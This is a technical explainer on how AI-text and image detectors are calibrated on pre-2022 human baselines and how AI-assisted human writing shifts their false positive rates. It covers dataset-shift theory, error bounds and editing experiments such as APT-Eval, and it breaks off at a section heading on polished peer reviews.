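# AI detectors and monitors when ordinary human work is made with AI help

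## How detectors learn what human work looks like

An AI detector is a program that estimates whether a text or an image came from a person or an AI model. It scores each item and flags it as AI-generated when the score passes a set threshold. Teachers run detectors on essays, editors run them on submissions, and researchers run them on whole archives to estimate how much of the writing is AI-generated. Pangram, a commercial text detector, has integrations with Substack and Gmail (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, *Hitting a Moving Target*, 2026). Organisations also use activity monitors, which track what people do on computers and accounts and raise an alert when something departs from the usual pattern.

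Detectors and monitors learn what is normal from a sample of human work, called the human baseline. Most baselines for text date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, many people have begun to write, take photographs and program with AI help. Some of what they make is AI-generated, meaning that a model produced the content. Some is AI-assisted, meaning that a person produced the content and AI edited or processed it. The growing difference between the old baseline and the work people now produce is called baseline drift.

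### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Two figures describe how well a detector works at a given threshold. The false positive rate is the share of human work it flags, and the detection rate is the share of AI-generated work it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

Epoch AI, a research group, measured both rates for three commercial detectors as they were in June 2026. The 495 human passages, each about 500 words long, came from blogs, fiction and scientific papers written by 99 authors before 2022. Three leading AI models each wrote one set of passages from a prompt of a few words and another by imitating five passages by a real author. The table below shows false positive rates for the human passages and detection rates for the AI passages. An AI passage that a detector judged "mixed" counts as not flagged.

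| Detector | Human passages flagged (of 495) | AI passages flagged, plain prompt (of 297) | AI passages flagged, imitated style (of 297) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 (0%) | 297 (100%) | 267 (90%) |
| GPTZero | 0 (0%) | 295 (99%) | 265 (89%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 (4%) | 296 (99.7%) | 244 (82%) |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 errors were on fiction. A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.1% would still have about a 60% chance of making no errors on 495 passages, so a score of zero doesn't rule out a small error rate. Larger samples give more precise estimates. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the documentation for a May 2026 version of Pangram, reports that the detector flagged 0.02% of 62,971 pieces of academic writing but 0.49% of 12,769 poems. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports that the company's own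 benchmarks give the later Pangram 4 a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or one error in about 24,000 documents.

A score threshold means little by itself. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures from RAID, a large public benchmark of human and AI text, for users who simply pick a round number. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector LLMDet flagged 96% of the human texts, while Binoculars flagged none. Developers therefore tend to choose an acceptable false positive rate first. They then score a calibration set of items known to be human and set the threshold so that only that share scores above it. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) did this for *SnapJudge*, a detector for mathematical papers, using roughly 350,000 human passages from papers of 2018 to 2020. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 350 of those passages score above the threshold. At 0.01%, only about 35 do, which is why strict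 thresholds need very large calibration sets.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a random AI item scores higher than a random human item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUC can still have a mediocre detection rate at the strict thresholds people use. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that a freely available version of Pangram had an AUC of 0.939 on RAID, against 0.871 for the next best open detector. But at thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, this version caught 72.0% of the fully AI-generated English texts, and Binoculars caught 72.7%.

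That 1% came from benchmark text, and it did not hold on the web. Visokay and colleagues also ran the open Pangram model on web pages archived before 2022, when so little AI was used on such pages that practically every flag must be a mistake. The model flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The errors clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have set them off. The error rate multiplied because these pages differed from the human text used to set the threshold.

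### The main designs

Most of the accurate text detectors are classifiers trained on many examples labelled "human" or "AI". The developer adjusts a neural network, often a language model, until its output separates the two. Image detectors can work the same way. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, trained a simple classifier on the output of large pretrained vision networks. They used 162,000 images from the generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 and as many photographs from ImageNet, a collection that dates from 2009. With the largest network, the AUC averaged 0.988 across ten generators, nine of which were not used in training.

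Other text detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a text's perplexity measures how improbable its actual words were on average. *AI-Generated Text Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2025) explains that AI text often has lower perplexity because it is fluent and regular. Binoculars refines this measure by dividing a text's perplexity by a second figure that it computes from a pair of language models. DetectGPT makes small changes to a text and checks how far its probability falls.

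These tests need no labelled training examples, but someone still has to set the threshold for what counts as too predictable, using a calibration set of human text. The tests also have trouble with well-known writing. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the example of the Declaration of Independence, which language models can predict easily because it was in their training data. The tests have also become less effective as newer models have appeared. Huang and colleagues found that, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, Binoculars caught no more than 0.2% of the scientific prose written by current leading models.

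Image generators leave traces that don't depend on what the picture shows. Many build a small grid of values and then enlarge it, which leaves regular distortions. These are hard to see in the image but appear in its frequency spectrum, which separates coarse gradations of light and colour from fine detail. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes an early detector that computed this spectrum and passed it to a classifier. Social networks routinely resize and compress images, which removes much of the finest detail and the traces in it. Cozzolino and colleagues found that their detector relied mainly on differences at low and middle frequencies, which survive such processing better.

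The image detector SPAI depends unusually heavily on its baseline of real images. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) says that SPAI models the spectra of real images and treats outliers as synthetic. If cameras start to process ordinary photographs in a new way, a detector of this type could label those photographs synthetic.

Watermark tests don't need a baseline of human writing, because the AI developer plants a signal while the model is writing. Where several next words would do equally well, a model normally picks one using a random number. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a scheme in which a secret key and the few preceding words supply the randomness instead. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices fit it. The check covers only Anthropic's models and works poorly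 on short passages, and a complete rewrite removes the mark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, access to the check is still restricted to selected organisations, such as regulators, media and educational institutions.

A watermark also cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Even if a person wrote the original, a translation carries the mark throughout because the model chose every word. A proofread essay may contain too few changes for the mark to be detectable.

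In 2026 general-purpose AI models became usable detectors as well. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave each model one document at a time and a fixed prompt, with no examples or tools. Across about 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the trained detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 human texts, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

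A language model asked to judge who wrote a text relies on what it absorbed in training, because nobody picks a human baseline for it. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text placed it before language models. The dates probably matter less than this suggests, because changing every year in 190 documents to 2026 altered at most four of the model's verdicts on who wrote the prose.

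### Building a training set for text

Emi and Spero describe how they built the first Pangram classifier. They began by collecting about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier. These included 15 million reviews, 7 million items from books and 3 million from scientific papers, but only 23,000 pieces of student writing and 16,000 emails. They set about 4 million documents aside for testing.

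Next they made AI counterparts, which they call synthetic mirrors. For a review, they gave a language model the star rating, the business name and the length of the original, and asked for a matching review. For an essay, they had the model propose a title for the human essay, then write a new essay under that title. They matched the documents because a classifier could otherwise score well by learning differences in length or topic, without learning anything about AI writing. For the same reason, they removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay".

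They trained a first classifier on about 360,000 examples and ran it over the rest of the human pool. The human documents it wrongly flagged became candidates for the next round. They made mirrors for up to 10,000 of these errors in each type of writing, added the originals and the mirrors to the training set, and trained again, repeating this until the results stopped improving. On the human documents they had set aside, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. That is a large gain, but those documents were also from 2021 or earlier. The procedure teaches a classifier to recognize unusual examples of older human writing, and it gives no direct evidence about new writing.

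The method is still standard, as Ren and colleagues confirm, but researchers make the AI version in different ways. Huang and colleagues took proofs and paragraphs from papers that were submitted between 2019 and 2021 and never revised. They cut out one passage at a time, gave the rest of the paper to one of 15 language models, and asked it to fill the gap in the style of the original. This produced 47,000 pairs of proofs and 45,000 pairs of prose passages. Ren and colleagues instead gave the model the human-written abstract of a scientific paper and asked it to rewrite the abstract while preserving the information.

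Developers would use newer text if they could be sure it was human. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of the web pages that automated crawlers can reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, up from near zero before 2022. Anyone who collected those pages and labelled them all human would mislabel roughly one in four.

Cleaning the collection with an existing detector doesn't solve this. The detector would let through the AI text it always misses and throw out the recent human writing that least resembles its old baseline, which is the writing a new baseline most needs. Desai and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they tested models on news articles published after the models' release. They relied on Pangram alone to identify which articles were human. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 articles that Pangram had passed, and they could not tell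 which detector was wrong. The remaining option is to pay people to write and find a way to ensure they do it unaided, which is expensive.

### Two meanings of "human"

"Human-written" hardly needed a definition for text from before 2022. For nearly every document in the baseline, a person had supplied the content and no AI model had written or edited any of it. A scientist who drafts a paper today and has a model correct the English has still supplied the content, but a model has edited the text.

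Detectors and benchmarks disagree on how to label human text edited with AI. Desai and colleagues ask separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose, and the benchmarks they draw on count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose. The lightest edits in one of those benchmarks change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold, so Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on these texts. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) defines "Fully Human-Written" to allow extremely minor AI help, but grammar fixes can put a text in one of the intermediate grades that some detectors now offer. Visokay and colleagues count AI-edited pages together with generated ones, so their 24% includes pages whose content came from people.

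Training data can determine whether a detector treats AI-assisted work as human or AI, even if no one deliberately made that choice. When a developer makes the AI half of a training set by having a model rewrite human abstracts, every item in that half has a person's content in a model's wording and is labeled "AI". A classifier trained on this data learns to flag AI-assisted work.

Detectors vary a good deal in how often they attribute prose to AI when a text combines human ideas with AI prose. In a sample of 860 documents from Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 did so for 81% of these texts, and a trained detector called ProseLens did so for 48%. Whether such a flag is a correct detection or a false positive depends on what the user means by "human". A publisher that bans all AI use would want the flag, but a university that lets students polish their English with AI would regard it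 as a false accusation.

The ambiguity affected few flags when few people wrote with AI help. It is unclear what will happen to flags once AI-assisted work is ordinary and the threshold is still based on writing from before 2022.

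## Theory: how a changed baseline alters error rates

Human work can drift from a baseline in several ways, some much easier to correct than others. Dataset shift is the general term for a difference between the data a system receives and the data its developer used to build it. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a spam filter that took a few years to develop, during which the spam may have changed.

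Let x stand for an item, or for the features of it that a detector measures, and let y be its correct label, "human" or "AI". Then p(x) is how often such items occur, and p(y) is the share of items with label y. A vertical bar means "among", so p(AI | x) is the share of AI items among those that look like x, and p(x | human) is the share of human items that look like x.

### Three kinds of shift

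Covariate shift is a change in p(x) while p(AI | x) stays the same. Suppose a detector that used to receive only academic papers begins to receive poems as well. At Pangram 3.3's published error rates, the false positive rate on an equal mix of papers and poems would be about 0.26%, which is 13 times the rate for papers alone, although nobody has changed how they write. The developer can correct this with old data, because poems from before 2022 still show what human poems look like. The developer can add more of them to the calibration set and choose a new threshold.

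Prior probability shift is a change in the class proportions, p(y), while each class looks the same as before. If people post more AI-generated text but human and AI texts don't otherwise change, the false positive rate stays the same, because it depends only on human texts. The detection rate also stays the same. But a flag is more likely to be correct, because more of the texts are AI-generated. *Shift Happens* (2021) explains that anyone who knows the new proportions can update a classifier's probabilities with Bayes' theorem.

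The distribution of features in human work, p(x | human), can also change. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, call such a change in the relationship between features and labels concept shift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes a harder case, in which the class proportions and the classes themselves change together, and finds no reason to think it rare. Writing since 2022 is probably an example, since there is more AI-generated text and more AI help in human work.

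Most of the theory deals with covariate shift and prior probability shift, which are the easier cases. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that each holds one conditional distribution fixed, which makes the mathematics manageable. When the human class changes, p(AI | x) and p(x | human) can both shift.

### The same sentence before and after

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is AI-generated equal the odds before reading it, multiplied by how many times more often the observed feature appears in AI texts than in human texts. A change in how often human texts have the feature therefore changes its strength as evidence.

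In an invented example, a certain kind of polished sentence appears in 2% of human texts and 40% of AI texts, and 10% of all texts are AI-generated. The odds that a text is AI-generated therefore start at 1 to 9. The sentence is 20 times as common in AI texts, so finding one raises the odds to 20 to 9, or a 69% chance.

Then many people start using a model to polish their drafts, and the sentence comes to appear in 20% of human texts. AI texts and their share of the total don't change. The sentence is now only twice as common in AI texts as in human ones, so the odds that a text containing it is AI-written are 2 to 9, or 18%. That is still above the 10% share of AI texts overall, so the sentence remains slight evidence of AI. But a detector built on the old texts would still treat it as strong evidence.

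This isn't covariate shift, because p(AI | x) fell from 69% to 18%. It isn't prior probability shift either, because the proportions never changed.

The example counts a polished draft as human. Labelling it AI instead would not make the problem simpler. If AI polishing accounts for all the extra human texts with the sentence, 92% of texts with the sentence would then count as AI. The human class would look much as it did before, but the AI class would be larger and its typical features would be different. Under either definition, p(AI | x) and the typical features of at least one class change.

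### Why reweighting old data fails

The standard correction for covariate shift is to give some old examples more weight than others. The weight is

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

If poems are three times as common as before, each poem in the old data counts three times. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) shows that this weight is best for large samples when the statistical model is too simple to fit the truth, and that equal weights are best when the model is correct.

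The method works because of a short piece of algebra, which *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) sets out. A classifier's average error on new data is the sum, over all x and y, of p_new(x) × p_new(y | x) × the error on that case. Since p_new(x) equals w(x) × p_old(x), the sum becomes

p_old(x) × w(x) × p_new(y | x) × error

If p_new(y | x) is the same as p_old(y | x), this is a weighted average over the old labelled examples, which the developer can calculate without new labels. If the two differ, the old labels don't follow p_new(y | x), and no choice of w(x) based on inputs alone will correct them.

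In the example of the polished sentence, reweighting makes matters worse. The sentence appeared in 5.8% of all old texts and appears in 22% of new ones, so each old text with the sentence gets a weight of about 3.8. But 69% of those old texts are labeled "AI", so training a classifier on the weighted data would put nearly four times as much emphasis on a pattern that no longer holds. The weighted data also overstate the prevalence of AI-generated texts in the collection, implying about 20% when the true share is still 10%.

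Reweighting can fail even where the old labels are still right. Some AI-assisted work may look like nothing in the old data, in which case p_old(x) is zero and the weight is undefined, since there are no old examples to count more heavily. If such work is merely very rare in the old data, a handful of examples can get very large weights. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a classifier can then depend on a few data points, or even on one.

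### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out how badly a classifier can do when both the items and their labels may have changed. For any classifier,

new error ≤ old error + d₁ + labelling difference

The term d₁ is twice the largest difference in frequency that any set of items shows between the old and new data. The labelling difference is the average gap between p_old(AI | x) and p_new(AI | x), taken over either the old items or the new ones, whichever gives the smaller number.

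A crude detector that flags every text with the polished sentence had an error of 7.8% on the old data, because it flagged some human texts (1.8% of all texts) and missed some AI texts (6%). Here d₁ is twice the rise in the share of texts flagged, from 5.8% to 22%, or 32.4 points, and the labelling difference is 4.2 points. Adding these to the old error gives a bound of about 44% on the new error. The actual new error is 24%, because the detector now flags human texts that make up 18% of the total and still misses the same 6%.

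Ben-David and colleagues expected the labelling difference to be small in practice. That is reasonable for their example of adapting a spam filter to a new user, since people mostly agree on what spam is. It is doubtful for AI-assisted work, because AI help changes what a given sentence indicates about its author.

It is also impossible to estimate the distance d₁ accurately from a limited sample without assumptions about the data, so Ben-David and colleagues give a second bound. It replaces d₁ with a distance based only on the sets of items on which two classifiers of the chosen type could disagree. One can estimate this distance from unlabelled data, essentially by training a classifier to tell old items from new ones. The better the classifier does, the further apart the two collections are.

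The second bound has another term, λ, which is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of that type can achieve on the old and new data. If the polished sentence is the only evidence, the best rule for both periods is to flag nothing. That rule misses the 10% of texts that are AI-generated in each period, so λ is 20% and the bound again comes to 44%, before an allowance for sampling error. Measuring λ requires correct labels for the new items. A developer can therefore use unlabelled data to detect that writing has changed, but not to determine whether any one detector could handle both old and new writing.

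### How far the false positive rate can rise

Both bounds are on total error, which combines false accusations with missed AI text. A separate bound on false positives takes only a short derivation.

Let F be the set of items that a detector flags, and suppose the developer has set the threshold so that at most a share a of old human work falls in F. Now compare old human work with new human work. For any set of items, one can ask what share of each falls inside it. The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference between those shares over all possible sets. Since F is one such set, its share of human work cannot have risen by more than TV. So

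new false positive rate ≤ a + TV

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) proves this for conformal calibration, which sets a threshold by ranking a new item among known human ones. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold whose false positive rate is above *a* from the start.

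The polished-sentence detector reaches the limit exactly. It flagged 2% of old human texts. The share of human texts containing the sentence has since risen by 18 percentage points, so the detector now flags 20% of human texts.

Collecting more calibration texts from the old period doesn't reduce the TV term. In *Steer-to-Detect*, Liang and Li (2026) prove a guarantee for a threshold set on a sample of human texts. With 95% confidence, the true false positive rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the target for 10,000 calibration texts, and within 0.14 points for a million. Those margins account only for sampling error.

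When only some people have changed how they work, TV is at most the share of texts affected. If 5% of today's human texts are AI-assisted and the other 95% resemble the old baseline, TV is at most 0.05, so the false positive rate can rise by at most five percentage points. For a detector with a target false positive rate of 0.01%, a five-point rise would be 500 times the target.

As Mandap and colleagues note about their own result, the bound is hard to turn into a guarantee for an actual detector because TV, like d₁, can't be estimated precisely from a modest sample. (TV is half of d₁, applied to human work alone.) They also treat a flag as evidence only that a text departs from the human reference sample, since people outside that sample can write differently without using AI.

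### A worked example with scores

The bound covers the worst case. To see a more typical effect, suppose a detector's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Human scores centre on 0 and AI scores on 3, and the developer sets the threshold at 2.326 to get a false positive rate of 1%. The table shows what happens if human scores move towards the AI scores while the AI scores stay the same. The last column assumes that 10% of items are AI-generated.

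| Centre of human scores | Threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.326 | 1.0% | 75% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 2.326 | 3.4% | 75% | 71% |
| 1 | 2.326 | 9.2% | 75% | 47% |
| 1 | 3.326 (reset) | 1.0% | 37% | 81% |

In a set of 100 AI items and 900 human ones, the detector originally flags 75 AI items and 9 human ones. After human scores rise by 1, it flags the same 75 AI items and 83 human ones, so most of the items it flags are human work. Raising the threshold to 3.326 brings the false flags back down to 9, but the detector then catches only 37 AI items. The developer also needs recent human work to set the new threshold.

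The detection rate stays the same because the AI scores haven't changed. The AUC falls only from 0.98 to 0.92, which still looks respectable, so neither metric makes the ninefold rise in the false positive rate obvious.

A given shift raises the false positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. With a threshold set for 0.1%, a shift of 1 raises the rate to 1.8%, an 18-fold increase. With one set for 0.01%, the rate rises to 0.33%, a 33-fold increase. The stricter threshold still wrongly flags fewer people, but its advertised error rate is a worse guide to the real one.

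The example also assumes that everyone's scores move by the same amount. Suppose instead that 80% of people write as before and the scores of the other 20%, who use AI to edit, rise by 2. The average shift is 0.4, and a uniform shift of that size would give a false positive rate of 2.7%. The uneven shift gives 8.2%. The rate among people who use AI to edit is 37%, and they make up about nine in ten of those wrongly flagged. Mandap and colleagues note that a guarantee for the whole population doesn't protect each subgroup, and the same is true of an overall rate measured in an audit.

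In this example, a uniform shift of 1 gives a TV of 0.38 between old and new human scores, so the bound a + TV is 39%, while the actual error rate is only 9.2%. The bound is so high because TV counts every difference between the two distributions, including differences among low scores that never come near the threshold. The share of human items that used to score just below the threshold matters more. Here, 8.2% of old human scores were within 1 point below it, and the shift turns exactly those items into additional false positives.

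Liang and Li use that idea in a different bound, which measures drift as the average distance texts move in the detector's internal representation. The false positive rate can rise by roughly the share of human texts that used to score within some margin below the threshold, plus a term for texts that moved further than the margin. The bound suits light editing, which may change nearly every text but only a little. TV could then be large even if hardly any text had moved far enough to be flagged.

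### The ceiling on any detector

Resetting the threshold reduces detection so much because human and AI scores overlap more than they used to. A better detector might find other features that still separate the two classes, but the total variation (TV) distance between human work and AI work limits how well any detector can classify a single item. This distance is different from the one between old and new human work.

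Balanced accuracy is the average of two figures, the share of human items that a detector passes and the share of AI items that it flags. Ren and colleagues prove that

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2

Balanced accuracy equals one half plus half the difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate. That difference is the share of AI work flagged minus the share of human work flagged, so it can't exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions. Balanced accuracy therefore can't exceed one half plus half of TV. If human and AI work were identically distributed, TV would be 0 and no detector could beat a coin toss. If they didn't overlap, TV would be 1 and a perfect detector would be possible.

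Mandap and colleagues show that the smallest possible sum of the two error rates is 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of AI and human work. They also show that a detector achieves this minimum by flagging every item that is more probable as AI work than as human work. This requires exact knowledge of both distributions, which no developer has.

In the bell-curve example, the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI scores is initially 0.87, which puts the ceiling on balanced accuracy at 93%. After human scores move by 1, TV falls to 0.68 and the ceiling to 84%. Keeping the original threshold then gives a balanced accuracy of 83%, close to the ceiling, while resetting it to restore the 1% false positive rate gives 68%. A user who cared equally about both errors would keep the threshold, but one who mainly feared false accusations would reset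 it. Balanced accuracy weighs the two errors equally by definition, so it can't be used to decide which error matters more.

Because the distance between the two classes (TV) limits a detector's accuracy, a measured accuracy also puts a lower bound on that distance. Ren and colleagues tested detectors on single sentences from scientific abstracts. When the training and test sentences came from the same AI model, balanced accuracy almost always exceeded 89%, which by the formula means that TV was at least 0.78 for a single sentence. This suggests that overlap between human and AI prose is not yet the main obstacle to detection, at least for abstracts that people wrote without AI. The experiments did not cover mixed work, such as a human draft with AI edits, where the overlap is likely to be greatest.

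Averaging the scores of several independent items from the same source raises the ceiling. Suppose a teacher has four independent essays from a student who either generated all of them or wrote all of them. In the bell-curve example after a shift of 1, averaging the four scores raises the ceiling from 84% to 98%. Mandap and colleagues caution against treating the words of one long document as separate items in this way, because they are not independent.

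### What unlabelled data leave open

A simple example shows why recent unlabelled text alone is not enough to estimate how much people's writing has changed and how much AI text there is.

Suppose a phrase occurs in 10% of old human texts and 60% of AI texts, and that it now occurs in 30% of all texts. Let s be the AI share today and q the share of today's human texts that contain the phrase. Then

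0.30 = 0.60 × s + q × (1 − s)

This is one equation with two unknowns. The table gives three of its solutions and, for each, the chance that a text containing the phrase is AI-generated.

| Human texts with the phrase today (q) | AI share of all texts (s) | Chance that a text with the phrase is AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (people have not changed) | 40% | 80% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% |

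All three rows fit the data perfectly, so the uncertainty affects individual flags as well as the prevalence estimate. Depending on which row is correct, the same phrase in the same document could mean an 80% chance of AI or no chance.

Collecting more unlabelled text would measure the 30% more precisely but wouldn't change the rows. Counting more phrases doesn't help by itself either, because each new phrase adds both an equation and an unknown, the rate at which people use it today. The data do limit the AI share to between 0% and 50%, because above 50%, AI texts alone would push the phrase's overall rate above 30%.

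Choosing between the standard kinds of shift is itself an assumption. If only the class proportions have changed (prior probability shift), people still use the phrase 10% of the time, and the AI share is 40%. If 10% of the old collection was AI-generated, then 40% of its texts with the phrase and about 5% of those without it were AI-generated. Under covariate shift, those two rates still hold for today's texts, which gives an AI share of 15%. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states more generally that, under its assumptions, data alone can't distinguish prior probability shift from covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) adds that some changes satisfy both definitions, unless one rules this out by convention.

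Developers can generate new AI text whenever they like. In this example, the covariate-shift answer would require 78% of today's AI texts to contain the phrase. A developer who generated new text and still found the phrase in 60% of it could reject that answer, provided the prompts resembled the ones people really use. There is no equally easy way to produce new human text, so the human rate q remains unknown.

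A further assumption must either set that rate or make it unnecessary to know. One option is to assume a limit on how much the human rate of the phrase has risen. If the rise is no more than five percentage points, the AI share must be between 33% and 40%. Measured drift in human writing from before 2022 could suggest such a limit, but people who now write with AI help may not change at the old pace.

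Another option is to find a kind of text that AI produces and people never do. Ren and colleagues use an estimation method like this, which learns from one labelled class and assumes that the highest scores contain no items from the other class. Suppose a second phrase occurs in 20% of AI texts and no human texts, and that 5% of today's texts contain it. The AI share must then be 25%, which implies that the human rate of the first phrase is 20%. This estimate is fairly sensitive to the assumption that people never use the second phrase. If 1% of human texts now contain it, the true AI share is 21%. AI editing makes the assumption especially doubtful, because a model that edits a person's draft can insert phrases that people supposedly never use.

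The most direct solution is a verified human sample of recent work known to have been made without AI, or with only the kinds of AI help that the user accepts. If 200 of 1,000 such texts contained the first phrase, the human rate would be about 20%, give or take 2.5 points, and the AI share would be between 20% and 29%. The sample can also be used to test a detector without a theory of drift. Mandap and colleagues calculate that a detector must be tested on at least 2,995 independent human documents, and flag none of them, to show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 0.1%. The documents must be recent because they have to represent the people on whom the detector will be used.

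## Experiments that add AI edits to human writing

The most direct way to measure how AI editing affects a detector's scores is to take a text known to be written by a person, have a model edit it, and score both versions. The writer, subject and date stay the same, so any new flag must come from the edit. Researchers have done this with blog posts, emails, speeches, Arabic news and peer reviews. The share of edited texts flagged ranged from almost none in some experiments to nearly nine in ten in others.

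### APT-Eval

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, built a test set called APT-Eval from 300 human texts written before language models were widely used, 50 each of blog posts, emails, news stories, game reviews, paper abstracts and speeches. They prompted five models to edit each text in 11 ways. Four were degrees of polishing, described as "extremely minor", "minor", "slightly major" and "major", and the other seven specified the share of words to change, from 1% to 75%. They discarded versions whose meaning had moved too far from the original, which left about 14,400 edited texts.

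The prompt asked for "extremely minor" polishing and said the difference from the original must also be extremely minor. It didn't define the term further, so the amount of editing depended on the model. Under this instruction, GPT-4o altered about 15% of a text on average and Llama 3.1 70B altered 6%, counting insertions, deletions and substitutions. GPT-4o altered roughly as much when told to edit 10% of the words. In one game review, Llama's lightest version corrected "breaks" to "brakes" and spelled out "Imo". The player had also written that the game was really great and fun, which Llama's "major" version changed to "an exceptional and engaging title".

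Saha and Feizi ran twelve detectors on these texts. One was GLTR, a research tool from 2019 that checks how often a text uses the words a language model ranks as most likely. Its published false positive rate on the untouched originals is 6.83%. It flagged 40.87% of the texts after GPT-4o's lightest edits and 39.19% after Llama 3.1's, which changed less than half as much. When the instruction was to change only 1% of the words, GLTR still flagged 26.85%.

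GLTR flagged 52.31% of the lightest edits by Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. Among the commercial detectors, ZeroGPT and Pangram flagged fewer of these edits and GPTZero flagged more. The table gives their rates in early 2025.

| Detector | Threshold in the test | Untouched texts flagged, as published | Flagged after the lightest Llama-2-7B edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGPT | 0.2525 | 3.67% | 32.31% |
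| Pangram | 0.01 | 0% | 42.56% |
| GPTZero | 0.03 | 7.5% | 64.71% |

Saha and Feizi used unusual thresholds, chosen to separate the 300 originals from 300 AI-generated texts as accurately as possible. For Pangram, that meant flagging any text that scored above 0.01. This low threshold gave the best accuracy because Pangram missed a quarter of the AI texts even at that setting. Customers relying on Pangram's own verdicts would probably have seen fewer edited texts flagged. The Llama-2 column covers only 196 texts because the other 104 edits failed the check on meaning.

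The published false positive rates also appear to use the wrong denominator. GLTR's rate of 6.83% can't be a share of the 300 originals, because that would be 20.5 texts. It equals 41 of the 600 human and AI texts that Saha and Feizi used to set the thresholds, and the other detectors' rates fit the same denominator. If so, GLTR wrongly flagged 41 of the 300 originals, or 13.7%, and light editing tripled its rate instead of multiplying it by six. GPTZero's rate on originals would be 15% and ZeroGPT's 7.3%, while Pangram's would still be zero.

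The correction makes little difference to the commercial detectors, whose flags rose steeply either way. It matters more for Fast-DetectGPT, a faster successor to DetectGPT. It flagged 10.07% of the texts in which a model had changed 1% of the words. This is higher than the published 6% for the originals, but if the true rate on the originals was 12%, the edits had no visible effect.

More editing didn't reliably produce more flags. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 9.59% of texts when a model was told to change 75% of the words, slightly fewer than when it was told to change 1%. A detector built on the language model RoBERTa flagged 47.69% of texts with minor polishing and 51.98% with major polishing. With detectors like these, readers can infer almost nothing from a flag on an edited text about how much a model changed.

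The editing model and the kind of writing mattered more. On average, the detectors flagged 45% of texts after Llama-2's lightest edits, compared with 25% to 32% for the four newer models. Saha and Feizi suggest that newer models write more like people. After the lightest edits, the detectors flagged 33% to 56% of speeches, depending on the model, but only 16% to 31% of paper abstracts.

That ranking of genres doesn't hold for every detector. In *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026), the language model Claude Haiku, used as a detector, wrongly labelled 47% of the untouched human material from abstracts as AI, but under 4% of the material from reports. With so many false flags on untouched abstracts, the number of flags after editing is a useful measure of the editing's effect only after subtracting the flags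 that were there before.

### The same test in Arabic

Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, using 400 Arabic news and blog articles from 2020 or earlier. Ten models edited each article at four levels, from 10% to 75% of the words. The 14 candidate detectors were four commercial detectors and the same ten models, instructed to answer only "AI" or "Human".

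Polishing affected Originality.ai the most. It was the best commercial detector on unedited articles, wrongly flagging 8% of them, but it flagged 88% after Mistral or Gemma 3 had polished them at the 10% level. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best of the general models, flagged 16.5% of the originals, about 35% after the same level of polishing by Mistral, and 42% after polishing by LLaMA 3.

The Arabic edits may have been heavier than their labels suggest. Saha and Feizi threw out versions whose similarity in meaning to the original fell below 85%, but Almohaimeed and colleagues removed only those below 5%. An article could therefore stay in the 10% group even if the model ignored the instruction and rewrote half of it. Heavier editing can't be the whole explanation, because Claude flagged far fewer of the same Mistral-edited articles than Originality.ai did. The Originality.ai figures are also for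 a 2025 version, which may have been trained on less Arabic text than English.

### Polished peer reviews in 2026

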